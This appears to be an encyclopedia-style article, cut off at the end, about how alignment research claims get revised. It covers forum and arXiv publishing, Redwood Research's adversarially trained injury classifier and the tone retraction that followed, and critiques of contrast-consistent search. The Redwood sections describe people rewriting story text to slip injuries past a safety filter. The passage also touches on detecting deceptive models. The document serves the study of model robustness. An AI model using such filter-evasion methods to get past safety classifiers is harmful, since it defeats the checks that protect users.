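# Public retractions and negative results in AI alignment research

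## How alignment claims are published and what counts as taking one back

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when a system does not. Researchers at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at nonprofit institutes and at universities publish theorems, experiments on language models, forecasts and plans for further research. Some of their claims turn out to be wrong or overstated, and sometimes the authors or other researchers say so in public. A retraction is a public statement by authors or a publisher that readers should no longer rely on a claim or a work. A negative result is a finding that a method or effect did not do what researchers hoped, from a test that could have shown it if it had. Several milder ways of revising a claim fall between the two. An author's choice among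 them depends a good deal on where the claim first appeared, because each outlet has its own checks and its own ways of changing published work.

### Where results appear and who checks them

A large share of alignment work appears first, or only, on two connected web forums. One of them, LessWrong, is a discussion site about reasoning that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and it also carries a lot of writing on AI. According to the LessWrong FAQ, moderators look at every new post and sort it as spam, a personal blogpost or frontpage material, and they may reject posts from new users. They judge whether a post suits the site and leave it to readers to check whether it is correct, through comments and votes. The votes add up to a score called karma, and votes from users with more karma count for more. LessWrong asks users to treat an upvote as "I want to see more of this", so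 a high score can reflect interest as much as accuracy. Authors with enough karma (50 for a personal post, 2,000 for a frontpage one) may also delete comments beneath their own posts, which gives them some control over the most natural place for criticism.

The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is the narrower of the two. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members can post without review. Other people's submissions wait in a queue for up to three days, during which readers can already comment on them on LessWrong. Members can also promote LessWrong posts that they think are good enough to the Forum. The founders argued that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" would serve a young field better than journals or conferences. Membership therefore matters, and how it is granted has caused some friction. In *The Alignment Forum should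 have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher whom the moderators had rejected described a long and opaque process. The administrators replied under the post that they accept almost no applications and prefer to invite people.

Companies and institutes also publish on their own websites, where the organisation decides what to publish and whether to correct it later. Any review is internal or by invitation, and only some teams ask outside researchers to comment on drafts. The people who write these pages often also write on the forums and in academic papers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and Harvard, among others, and appeared on arXiv.

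arXiv is a free repository to which researchers upload papers, usually before any journal or conference has accepted them. Its own page on *Volunteer Moderators* describes "quick checks" for subject area and scholarly character. If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper appears. The technology news site The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer-science section now expects survey and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere first, because language models have made such papers easy to mass-produce, but ordinary research papers are exempt.

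arXiv's real strength is its record of changes. Authors can upload a corrected version, and all earlier ones stay public, although the help page *To replace an article* adds that the daily mailings leave out revisions after the fifth version. Withdrawal is a separate procedure. As *Withdrawing an article* explains, it creates a new version that shows the reason for the withdrawal and offers no full text. Readers who arrive at the paper see this version by default. They can still open the old text, under a banner that tells them the current version is withdrawn.

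Conferences are the one channel where independent experts routinely judge a paper before it appears. The largest in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Reviewing at ICML is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The system is under strain. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, reports that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. Reviewers have only a few weeks to read their share. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 people who were reviewing in return for submitting had used language models against rules they had agreed to.

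Acceptance also does not guarantee that anybody has checked the details. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes invented references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted. GPTZero, the company that found them, was promoting a citation-checking product at the time and did not examine whether the papers' findings were wrong. The NeurIPS board held that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objected that citations are part of the support for a claim and that the board was tolerating some fictional evidence.

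Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach an erratum. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them. By contrast, ACM, the computing society, has a written policy with separate procedures for withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal. Journals that follow the Committee on Publication Ethics can also publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers during an investigation. The committee recommends one when the matter will take several months to settle, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

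### Five kinds of revision

Alignment researchers have revised published claims in at least five ways:

- Formal retraction. The authors or the publisher declare that readers should not rely on the work. An example from AI research outside alignment is in Retraction Watch's *‘Squared blunder’* (2025): a Google engineer withdrew an arXiv preprint after a reader noticed that "linear regression" had become "straight relapse" in it.
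- Correction of an error. Part of the work changes and the rest stands, as when a formula that a paper gives as exact turns out to be only an upper bound.
- Withdrawal of tone or emphasis. The data stay as they were, but the authors say they made too much of them. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, did this in 2022 with its announcement of a classifier for injuries in fiction.
- Negative result about one's own method. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool it had invested in heavily, did worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests.
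- Abandonment of an agenda. The researchers stop because they no longer expect the work to pay off, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did in 2020 with research directions it had begun three years earlier.

The categories overlap. A negative result may lead a team to abandon an agenda, and a correction can withdraw most of the original claim. On a forum or blog, an author can publish any of these revisions as a new post and either leave the old post untouched or add a note to it about the new one (an in-place notice).

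In self-correction, authors revise their own claim, with the advantage of knowing about failed runs and private doubts that never reached the paper. In refutation, someone else shows that the claim fails. Outsiders have less reason to protect the claim, but they need enough of the code, data or proof to test it. In 2023, for example, a group at Google DeepMind refuted a claim about contrast-consistent search, a method other researchers had developed for extracting knowledge from a language model without labelled examples.

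A refutation need not lead to a correction. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI that helped establish the training of language models on human preferences, includes a formula about "best-of-n" sampling. In this procedure a model writes n answers and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picks the best. The formula is meant to give the distance between the selected answers and the model's usual ones, measured as a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another):

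KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, the formula gives a distance of about 0.64. But for a model that always writes the same answer, the true distance is zero, because picking the best of four identical answers changes nothing. Researchers later proved that the formula gives an upper bound, which Schaeffer and colleagues call loose. In the meantime, several studies had used the formula to examine what happens when a model is optimised too hard against a reward. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to work out whether or how the right values would change those studies' results.

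### How rare formal retractions are

Alignment papers that their authors formally retracted over a wrong result are hard to find, both in preprint servers' withdrawal notices and on news sites that follow retractions. In February 2026, the preprint server Research Square withdrew *Alignment-Induced Flattening in Large Language Models* because the manuscript named a language model as an author, which the server's rules forbid. The withdrawal was unrelated to the paper's findings.

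No count of retractions in alignment alone seems to exist, and the nearest figures are for machine learning as a whole. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv between its launch and September 2024, and used a language model to sort them by the reason given. About 40% of the withdrawals cited a critical error in facts, methods or proofs. Others were for unfinished work or because another publication had absorbed the paper, so a withdrawal is often not a retraction. In arXiv's machine-learning section, 1.3% of papers were withdrawn, compared with 8.0% in differential geometry. Rao and colleagues found a similar mix of reasons across the larger subjects, which suggests that roughly one machine-learning paper in 200 was withdrawn over a critical error (1.3% × 40% ≈ 0.5%).

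This low rate is weak evidence that the papers are sound. One bad measurement usually invalidates only part of an experimental paper, whereas a hole in a proof often leaves a mathematician with nothing to publish. Schaeffer and colleagues also call voluntary withdrawal after acceptance "culturally abnormal" in machine learning, even when the authors admit the mistake. Outsiders cannot easily force a withdrawal either. When MIT lost confidence in the data behind a paper on AI and scientific discovery, it told the author to request a withdrawal from arXiv. The author had not done so, and MIT, which understood that only authors could file such a request, publicly asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. On a forum, an author with second thoughts can edit the post or write another in minutes. Most revisions in alignment are therefore of the other four kinds.

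### When a failure counts as a negative result

A project can fail because the money runs out, the code has a bug, or the model is too small to have the ability the researchers want to study. These failures don't show whether the idea was good. A failure is a negative result only if the test would have shown success if the idea worked.

Suppose a team wants to find complaints among customer reviews of a kettle, and suspects that a language model already separates complaints from praise in its internal computations. As the model processes a review, it computes activations, the numbers inside the network that lead from the input to the output. Real models compute many thousands of them, but this example uses three. They are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4 for "the kettle arrived broken", and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for "lovely kettle, thank you".

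A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from the activations using one weighted sum. The team labels 1,000 reviews by hand, and a standard fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate the complaints from the rest. Say the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, with a constant of −0.8. The review of the broken kettle then scores 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.6, and the review of the lovely one scores 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −1.2. Any score above zero counts as a complaint. The probe is right on 95% of 200 further kettle reviews that were not used in the fitting.

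The probe's accuracy has to be judged against a baseline, a simpler method on the same task. A list of words such as "broken" and "refund" gets 94%, so the probe has added almost nothing. For the comparison to be fair, the baseline needs as much care as the new method. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers claimed in a 2024 paper that their new training procedure beat a widely used one. Another researcher found that they had tuned the older procedure badly, but he documented the error only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication about it.

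The team next tries the probe on hotel reviews, half of which are complaints. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the data come from a different source than the training data. The probe gets 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Complaints about kettles nearly always mention damage, so the fitting procedure may have found weights that track damage rather than complaint, and testing on more kettle reviews would not have exposed this.

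The team now invents a more elaborate way of reading the activations, hoping it will carry over to hotels better than the linear probe, which becomes the baseline. Both methods learn from kettle reviews, and on the hotel reviews the new one gets 61% and the probe 60%. Whether this is a negative result depends on how many hotel reviews there were and whether the activations contain the information the methods are looking for. With only 20 hotel reviews, the standard error of each score, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 11 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a real advantage of ten points. With 2,000 reviews it is about one point, and an advantage of that size would be clear. The team should also fit a fresh probe on labelled hotel reviews. If that probe reaches 93% on other hotel reviews, the information was in the activations and the new method failed to use it. If it also stays near 60%,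 the model may hold no usable trace of the property, in which case no method of this sort could have succeeded on the test.

Even a sound negative result applies only to the model, data and version of the method tested. Researchers can abandon an agenda without ever running an experiment that could have settled whether it works, because they lose confidence in the approach or find a more promising one.

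## Authors who withdraw their own tone: Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research announced the results of its first project on adversarial training, and in September of that year it said the announcement had been too positive. The original post, its comments, the update and the conference paper are all still public.

### The task and the filter

Some future AI systems may work in settings where a single failure would be a catastrophe, so a good average record is not enough. Redwood, which started in 2021, wanted a small problem that resembled this one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to practise for it with fiction, and an early post, *Redwood Research's current project*, described the work while it was in progress.

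*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and has to write a fourth in which no one is injured. Injuries stand in for catastrophes. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut count as injuries, and so does a sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed.

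The system has two language models. The generator, further trained on a large archive of fan fiction, proposes a sentence. The classifier, a smaller model with 304 million parameters, estimates the probability that the sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator tries again, up to 100 times. Redwood set the threshold for its final classifier at 0.18%, so the system discards even a sentence with an estimated 99% chance of being harmless. At that setting, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little damage to the stories, because the generator could propose something else. Human raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

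The team then tried to make the classifier more reliable through adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers retrain the model with those inputs added to its training data. The hope is that the model learns to avoid similar failures in general. Redwood did this in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 snippets by hand. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then paraphrased such examples to produce another 12,514. In the last round, contractors used a rewriting tool to produce 4,904 more.

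The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Contractors kept changing a passage until the classifier let it through, while making sure that a human reader would still see an injury. In one session that Ziegler and colleagues document, the passage is about searching a building full of dead bodies. The classifier first gave it a 67% chance of being injurious, and about 20 minutes of substitutions lowered that to 0.6%.

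### What the original post claimed

In its announcement on the Alignment Forum, Redwood said that adversarial training had made the classifier more robust without hurting its performance on ordinary story text. It presented the work as progress towards techniques that could make deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while pursuing other aims) substantially less likely.

The most impressive result in the post did not come from adversarial training. About 2.5% of the generator's unfiltered sentences contained an injury. Filtering with the baseline classifier, which had seen no adversarial examples, cut the estimated rate to 0.003%, mostly because the threshold was very strict. Adversarial training then lowered the estimate to 0.002%, though the post acknowledged that the error bars were large.

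The estimated failure rates of Redwood's baseline and final classifiers are too uncertain to tell apart. The test set held 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, and each classifier missed two of the injurious ones. The estimates differ only because the calculation gives more weight to prompts for which the filter rejects most of the generator's proposals. Ziegler and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0 to 0.007% for the baseline and 0 to 0.0056% for the final classifier, and add that the true uncertainty is probably greater. Most of the misses were debatable. One was a remark that a man hadn't looked so good the last time somebody saw him, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk.

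The evidence for greater robustness came from timing the contractors. With the rewriting tool, they took 13 minutes on average to find an example that fooled the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to find one that fooled the final classifier.

The post also claimed that the tool made failures about 1,000 times cheaper to find. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone sampling at random would have to label around 30,000 sentences to find one failure, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes for about $8, a ratio of about 1,250 to 1.

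This comparison flatters the tool because it changes two things at once. Random sampling involves no attempt to find a failure, whereas the contractors were trying to cause one. To isolate what the tool contributes, one has to compare contractors who have it with contractors who don't. Redwood ran that experiment later, with these results:

| Average minutes to find one failure | Without the tool | With the tool | Speed-up from the tool |
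|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier | 20 | 13 | 1.5 times |
| Final classifier | 44 | 26 | 1.7 times |

At the same rate of pay, 20 minutes of unaided work costs about $12.30. Switching from random sampling to an unaided contractor cuts the cost by a factor of about 800 ($10,000 ÷ $12.30), and using the tool cuts it by a further factor of 1.5. Nearly all of the claimed advantage came from having a person look for failures on purpose.

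The two methods also find different examples. Random sampling finds injuries that the generator actually writes. Contractors could freely edit both the prompt and the final sentence, so many of their examples may be text that the generator would never have produced.

### Objections in the comments

In the comments under the post, readers questioned both the gain in robustness and the 1,000-fold saving. One commenter asked whether the project had worked at all. He had hoped for a method that would make failures many orders of magnitude harder for a person to find, but as far as he could tell the difficulty had only doubled. He wrote that several doublings might add up to something, but that the first was probably the easiest.

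One author replied that the post should have said more about this and that he too had hoped for a better result. He still thought the classifier was quite robust by machine learning standards. He guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure, and that the tool made attacks about ten times faster. The later experiment doesn't settle the first guess, because the contractors' 44-minute figure is mostly for borderline cases. The tenfold speed-up did not hold for the examples contractors found.

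The exchange that followed shows how easy the post was to misread. One reader objected that the improvement was surely three orders of magnitude, not a doubling. Another thought this figure was how much more effort random sampling took than the tool, and a third took it for the drop in the failure rate from filtering, but neither is an effect of adversarial training.

Another commenter objected that the 1,000-fold claim did not compare like with like, since contractors without the tool would also find failures far more often than 0.003% of the time. An author replied "That's right" and linked to the September update, which reported the new experiment.

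### The update of September 2022

Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author and the head of Redwood's adversarial training team, discussed the project on a podcast some weeks before the written revision. *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) covered how to evaluate robustness and what the team might do next. Ziegler posted the revision on 17 September under his forum name, as *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He thanked by name several people outside the author list who had commented on it in detail beforehand.

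The update began with a goal that the original post had left in the background, which was to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Redwood had fallen well short of it. Random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and some of the remaining failures were blatant. The authors wrote that the first post's tone had been too positive and that they regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished".

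Two new findings supported this. The team looked at the tool-assisted rewrites it had held out for validation, about two-thirds of which human labellers had marked as injurious. At a 50% threshold instead of the strict one, the classifier rated more than 99% of them harmless. In an appendix to their paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that the final classifier missed very few of these examples, but they used the strict threshold, which counts a score of just 1% as a detection. Training had raised most of the scores above 1%, but hardly any reached 50%.

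The second finding was a single example that Nate Thomas, another author, built with the rewriting tool. In it, a character's eyes explode and he "died instantly", followed by a string of irrelevant words about patrol vehicles and espionage. The classifier gave this passage a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. Finding it took about 40 minutes. The generator might never have written such a passage, but the project's aim was a classifier that would withstand deliberate attack.

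This example also weakens the claim by Ziegler and colleagues that the failures remaining after adversarial training were less severe than those before it. For evidence, one researcher blindly rated ten snippets from contractors for each classifier. The contractors had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they stayed near the borderline. A typical example only hints that one character slit another's throat the day before. The ratings therefore cover only the failures that contractors chose to submit, and anyone who looked for worse ones could have found them.

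Redwood added two notices to the original post. The one at the top says the tone was overly positive given "somewhat weak results" and links to the update. The other, above a discussion of conceptual lessons, says the authors no longer fully stand by what they wrote there. In that discussion they had argued, among other things, that filtering a generator's output might be good enough to make training a reliable generator unnecessary.

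### Why the authors did not call it a negative result

The update also says that the team had not "successfully demonstrated a negative result". The reasoning is sound, though it may look like an attempt to protect a favourite method. The team had several reasons to think that its test could have failed even if adversarial training works.

The classifier was small and could not fit even the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples that people had written for it. A larger model might have learned more from the same data. Contractors had also supplied mostly borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on blatant injuries such as exploding eyes, and it is unsurprising that it missed them.

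The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tool. Many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. More frequent retraining might have taught the classifier to resist each trick, forcing contractors to find new ones. The authors suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising signs that text had been through the tool. If so, the rise from 13 to 26 minutes is weak evidence of robustness to any other kind of attack.

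The task itself was also a problem, because the classifier could fail simply by not understanding that a sentence described an injury. Ziegler and his co-authors called this a failure of capability, which a better model would fix without teaching anyone much about alignment. They would have preferred a task in which only a competent model could cause the catastrophe. For example, if the task were to avoid vivid descriptions of injury, a model too weak to write one would almost never fail.

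A commenter on the first post suggested another change, penalizing classifiers for rejecting harmless text. The team could not then have relied on an extremely strict threshold, so failures would have been more common and differences between classifiers easier to measure. An author agreed that this might have been wise, but pointed out that the classifiers did not differ much at noticeably looser thresholds either.

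Redwood concluded only that a team that makes many mistakes along the way is unlikely to achieve robustness easily in a difficult setting. It remained enthusiastic about adversarial training. This shields the method from criticism, because the failure can be blamed on the project's flaws, and Redwood never ran the experiment on this task that might have counted against the method. When a reader asked why Redwood was stopping instead of fixing the problems it had listed, the reply was that fixing them would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer can check automatically.

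### What reached the formal record

One author promised an updated arXiv version with the new experiment, and both the arXiv and NeurIPS proceedings versions report the times with and without the tool. Neither version repeats the claim about 1,000-fold savings in its main text. The abstract is more careful than the forum post was, and says only that robustness increased against "the adversarial attacks that we trained on".

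Ziegler and colleagues also write in the main text of the conference paper that adversarial training did not eliminate failures, and that researchers on the team could build worse examples than the contractors did. They report that on ordinary text their best classifier missed two examples and their worst missed three. An appendix to the arXiv version describes an example that one researcher found after about an hour of trying, in which a character's heart explodes. According to the same appendix, a miscommunication with a vendor meant that the people labelling the test sets could not answer "Unsure", and they labelled many borderline examples as injuries.

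Another appendix lists techniques that had shown little promise, including an attempt to train a language model to write the attacks. In the forum post, the team had said they expected this not to work and hadn't bothered to try it.

The main text of the conference paper leaves out the authors' overall verdict. It doesn't say that the project missed its original goal, or that the measured gains might come from the classifier recognising traces the tool left. It also omits the finding that the classifier, at a threshold of 50%, called nearly all the validation rewrites harmless. A reader who knows only the conference paper gets accurate numbers and a fair list of limitations, and would probably take the project for a modest success.

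The abstract by Ziegler and colleagues on the official NeurIPS web page also contains a mistake. It says that adversarial training tripled the time needed to find a failure without the tool, but the paper reports an increase from 20 to 44 minutes, a factor of 2.2 with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.5. Tripling falls within that interval but is not the measured result, and the abstract in the paper itself says "doubling".

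### Praise for the update and criticism of the project

Readers welcomed the update. One wrote that it avoided "doubling down" on a positive framing of one's own research. Another said it gave them hope that people on the forums could overstate something, say "oops" and move on, and that Redwood seemed not to have made a similar error since. That is one person's impression, but it shows that admitting the mistake improved Redwood's standing with at least some readers. BlueDot Impact also recorded a narrated version, *Takeaways From Our Robust Injury Classifier Project*, for its courses.

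In a comment, Quintin Pope described giving the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3 and asking whether it contained violence or injury. The model got it wrong when it had to answer at once, but was much more reliable when prompted to go through the text line by line. Someone on Redwood's side replied that the passage had been built to fool one particular classifier, so another model's success on it proves little. The relevant test is how long it takes to find a failure when attacking the other model with the same tools.

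In 2023 a critique of Redwood appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first in a series of posts about alignment organisations. Among other things, it discussed how much Redwood had spent for what it had produced. Nate Thomas replied on Redwood's behalf that $20 million was the wrong figure to use, because about a third of it paid for running Constellation, a shared workspace, which would leave roughly $13 million. He added that Redwood expected most of its value to come from futures in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far, which is close to conceding that the early work had been expensive.

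Commenters on the critique also discussed whether the injury classifier had been new. One pointed out that researchers at Meta and elsewhere had been collecting adversarial examples for text models before Redwood started. Another guessed that perhaps 100 papers had done something similar, but still considered the approach underexplored and was glad that Redwood had tried it. Thomas agreed that this earlier work was the right comparison for the project. The paper had cited several examples of it, including Dynabench, a Meta platform on which people try to fool language models.

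Thomas did defend the result, saying that he had fooled Meta's Dynabench sentiment model by hand in about ten minutes but had needed Redwood's own tool to fool the injury classifier. This is one person's experience with two different tasks, and the contractors in Redwood's experiment fooled the final classifier without the tool in 44 minutes on average. Redwood's classifier also benefited from a threshold that let it reject a quarter of all harmless text. A fair comparison would allow both models the same rate of false alarms and have the same people attack them.

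## Outsiders rerun the experiment: searching for what a model knows

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding out whether a language model internally treats a statement as true. Redwood's researchers revised the account of their own project, but people who had not worked on CCS made most of the revisions to the account of it. They could do so because the original researchers had released their code and answered questions about it.

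CCS addresses a gap between what a model writes and the information inside it. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns from human ratings may make errors that the raters can't spot. Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable check. Varma (2024), in the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, pointed out that developers may train a model to perform well without fully understanding how it does so. A linear probe could read the information directly from the model's activations. Ordinary probes need labelled examples, which nobody can write for questions beyond human ability, so CCS looks for a probe without using labels.

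### How contrast-consistent search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) begin with yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". They write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and call the two texts a contrast pair. Exactly one text in each pair is true, but the method gets no information about which. The researchers run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the end of each.

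The two texts differ in both truth and their last word, and a probe could easily detect the last word instead of the truth. To prevent this, the researchers normalise the two groups separately. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation is always close to 5 after a "Yes" and close to 1 after a "No". After the subtraction it is close to 0 in both groups, so a probe can no longer use it to identify the last word. The researchers hope that most of the remaining difference within a pair reflects which answer is right.

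The probe takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers read as the probability that a text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. But a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also makes this term zero. The second term penalises that probe, because the term is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

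A probe that ignores its input gets its lowest loss by always answering 0.4. For a constant answer p, the loss is (2p − 1)² + p². Its slope, 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. A probe with a loss above 0.2 therefore scores worse on the method's own measure of consistency and confidence than one that has learned nothing.

The researchers answer a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checking whether the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high number means "yes" or "no", because a probe that gets every question wrong can be just as consistent and confident as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

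### The results and Burns's own caveats

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about a passage of text. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly had an accuracy of 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them give each answer equally often. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%.

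In one experiment, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. For UnifiedQA, a model specialised in answering questions, this lowered the accuracy of direct prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is limited evidence that CCS can find the right answer even when the model's output is wrong. Most of the other models were robust to the misleading text, and the researchers noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have performed worse only because the format was unfamiliar.

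The paper also makes a comparison that later critics took up. The researchers subtracted the activations of each "No" text from those of its "Yes" partner and found the direction along which these differences varied most, a standard technique called principal component analysis (PCA). PCA does not use the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, but it still scored 70.1%, about one percentage point less than CCS.

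Collin Burns, one of the two lead authors, explained what he took from the results in a forum post of December 2022, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He listed several things that the paper did not show:

- that future models will represent truth in a simple way when humans don't know the answer
- that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense
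- that researchers can tell what a model believes from what a human would say
- that the method can recover superhuman knowledge
- that it can catch a model that is actively deceiving people
- that it is robust enough for practical use (it still sometimes did no better than chance)

Burns loosely compared the result to "unsupervised mind reading". He suggested that an advanced model would represent only a few "truth-like" features, such as what is true and what a human would believe. He thought researchers could list these features with something like CCS and would then need only a little more information to pick out the model's own view. He presented this as a hypothesis and didn't claim that the paper had tested it.

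### Roger's reanalysis

In March 2023 the alignment researcher Fabien Roger published new experiments with CCS in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger (2023) called the research direction promising but thought that people had often "got a bit carried away" with what they took from Burns's paper. The criticism applies to readers at least as much as to Burns, whose list had already ruled out the boldest interpretations.

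Roger ran a modified version of the original code on two of the paper's models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. GPT-J had been trained only to predict the next piece of text, which made it closer to the models he cared about. He kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so that missing information could not explain a failure of CCS. His first result favoured the method. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, which suggests that CCS finds something the tasks have in common.

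He then measured a baseline that the paper had left out, an untrained probe with random weights. On some easy datasets, such probes averaged 75% accuracy. This is partly because the scoring rule flips the answers of any probe that scores below 50%. Also, when true and false texts have very different activations, many random directions will partly separate them. CCS still did better than the random probes, but comparing it with 50% guessing made its results look better than they were.

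Roger also asked whether the probe CCS finds is the only good one. Using an idea from the researcher Nora Belrose, he ran CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until he had 20 probes. On most datasets, accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there were many candidates for the model's "beliefs" and that choosing between them might be hard.

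The paper had not reported the loss on new questions. Roger found that it was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. (His footnote gives the right value but misprints 2p as 2p² in the formula.) On new questions, the probe often rated both texts in a pair as true, or both as false. It could still choose the right answer because it tended to rate the correct text as more likely to be true than the wrong one. CCS could therefore be accurate even when its probe didn't obey the rule the method was designed around. A histogram near the start of the paper had made the probe look better, but it showed the training data, and the caption didn't say so.

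In the paper, the text always ended with the answer. When Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after it, CCS did much worse on GPT-J's last layer. A probe trained with labels was unaffected, so the activations still held the information, but CCS no longer recovered it. Using activations from eight layers earlier helped a good deal.

In a footnote, Roger warned that the original code release contained "major bugs" and directed readers to his own repository or to one from EleutherAI, an open research group. He didn't describe the bugs in the post or say whether they affected the published numbers. His version differed only slightly from the original code and still gave high accuracy on the datasets he chose, so the main effect probably did not depend on the bugs.

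### What Burns conceded and what he disputed

Burns replied at length under Roger's post, agreeing with most of it and calling his own remaining objections nitpicks. He wrote that the authors had forgotten to state that the histogram used training data and had already fixed this in the conference version. He promised to fix the arXiv version too, and the caption there now includes this detail. Burns also agreed that future work should include a comparison with random probes.

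He disputed that the advantage over those probes was small, since raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors fivefold, from 25 in 100 to 5 in 100. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are fair. Roger had chosen datasets that the models could solve, and a random direction probably has the best chance on those.

The disagreement about the 20 probes was over what counts as a different feature. Burns said the paper had never claimed to find a unique direction, and he wanted to know whether the 20 probes gave different answers. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes can separate them, so the probes could all be separating the texts in the same way.

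One commenter made the same point with algebra. If every number in the activations is a copy of one underlying quantity plus a tiny amount of noise, each number works as a probe on its own. These probes are all at right angles to one another, yet they carry almost the same information. Roger had described his probes as using "completely different information", which doesn't follow from the angle between them. Burns had proposed in his own post searching for further truth-like features that were uncorrelated with the first, which would be the more relevant test. The 20 probes are good evidence that CCS doesn't capture everything about truth in a single direction, but much weaker evidence that the model contains 20 separate notions of truth.

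Another of Roger's experiments supports the same conclusion. He averaged the activations of the true texts and of the false texts, then removed the direction between the two averages. Afterwards, neither CCS nor a labelled probe could exceed about 50% accuracy. Burns thought this suggested that there was only one truth-like feature and that CCS had failed to find its exact direction.

Burns cared least about the loss on new questions. He regarded CCS as a way to sort examples into two clusters, and said researchers who wanted answers to superhuman questions could include those questions in the unlabelled training data. A commenter replied that papers on unsupervised learning still usually have a test set. Burns's defence works for a fixed list of questions, but less well for a lie detector that has to judge new statements.

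### A theorem about the loss

The strongest criticism was *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, published in December 2023 by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other way of dividing the questions in two.

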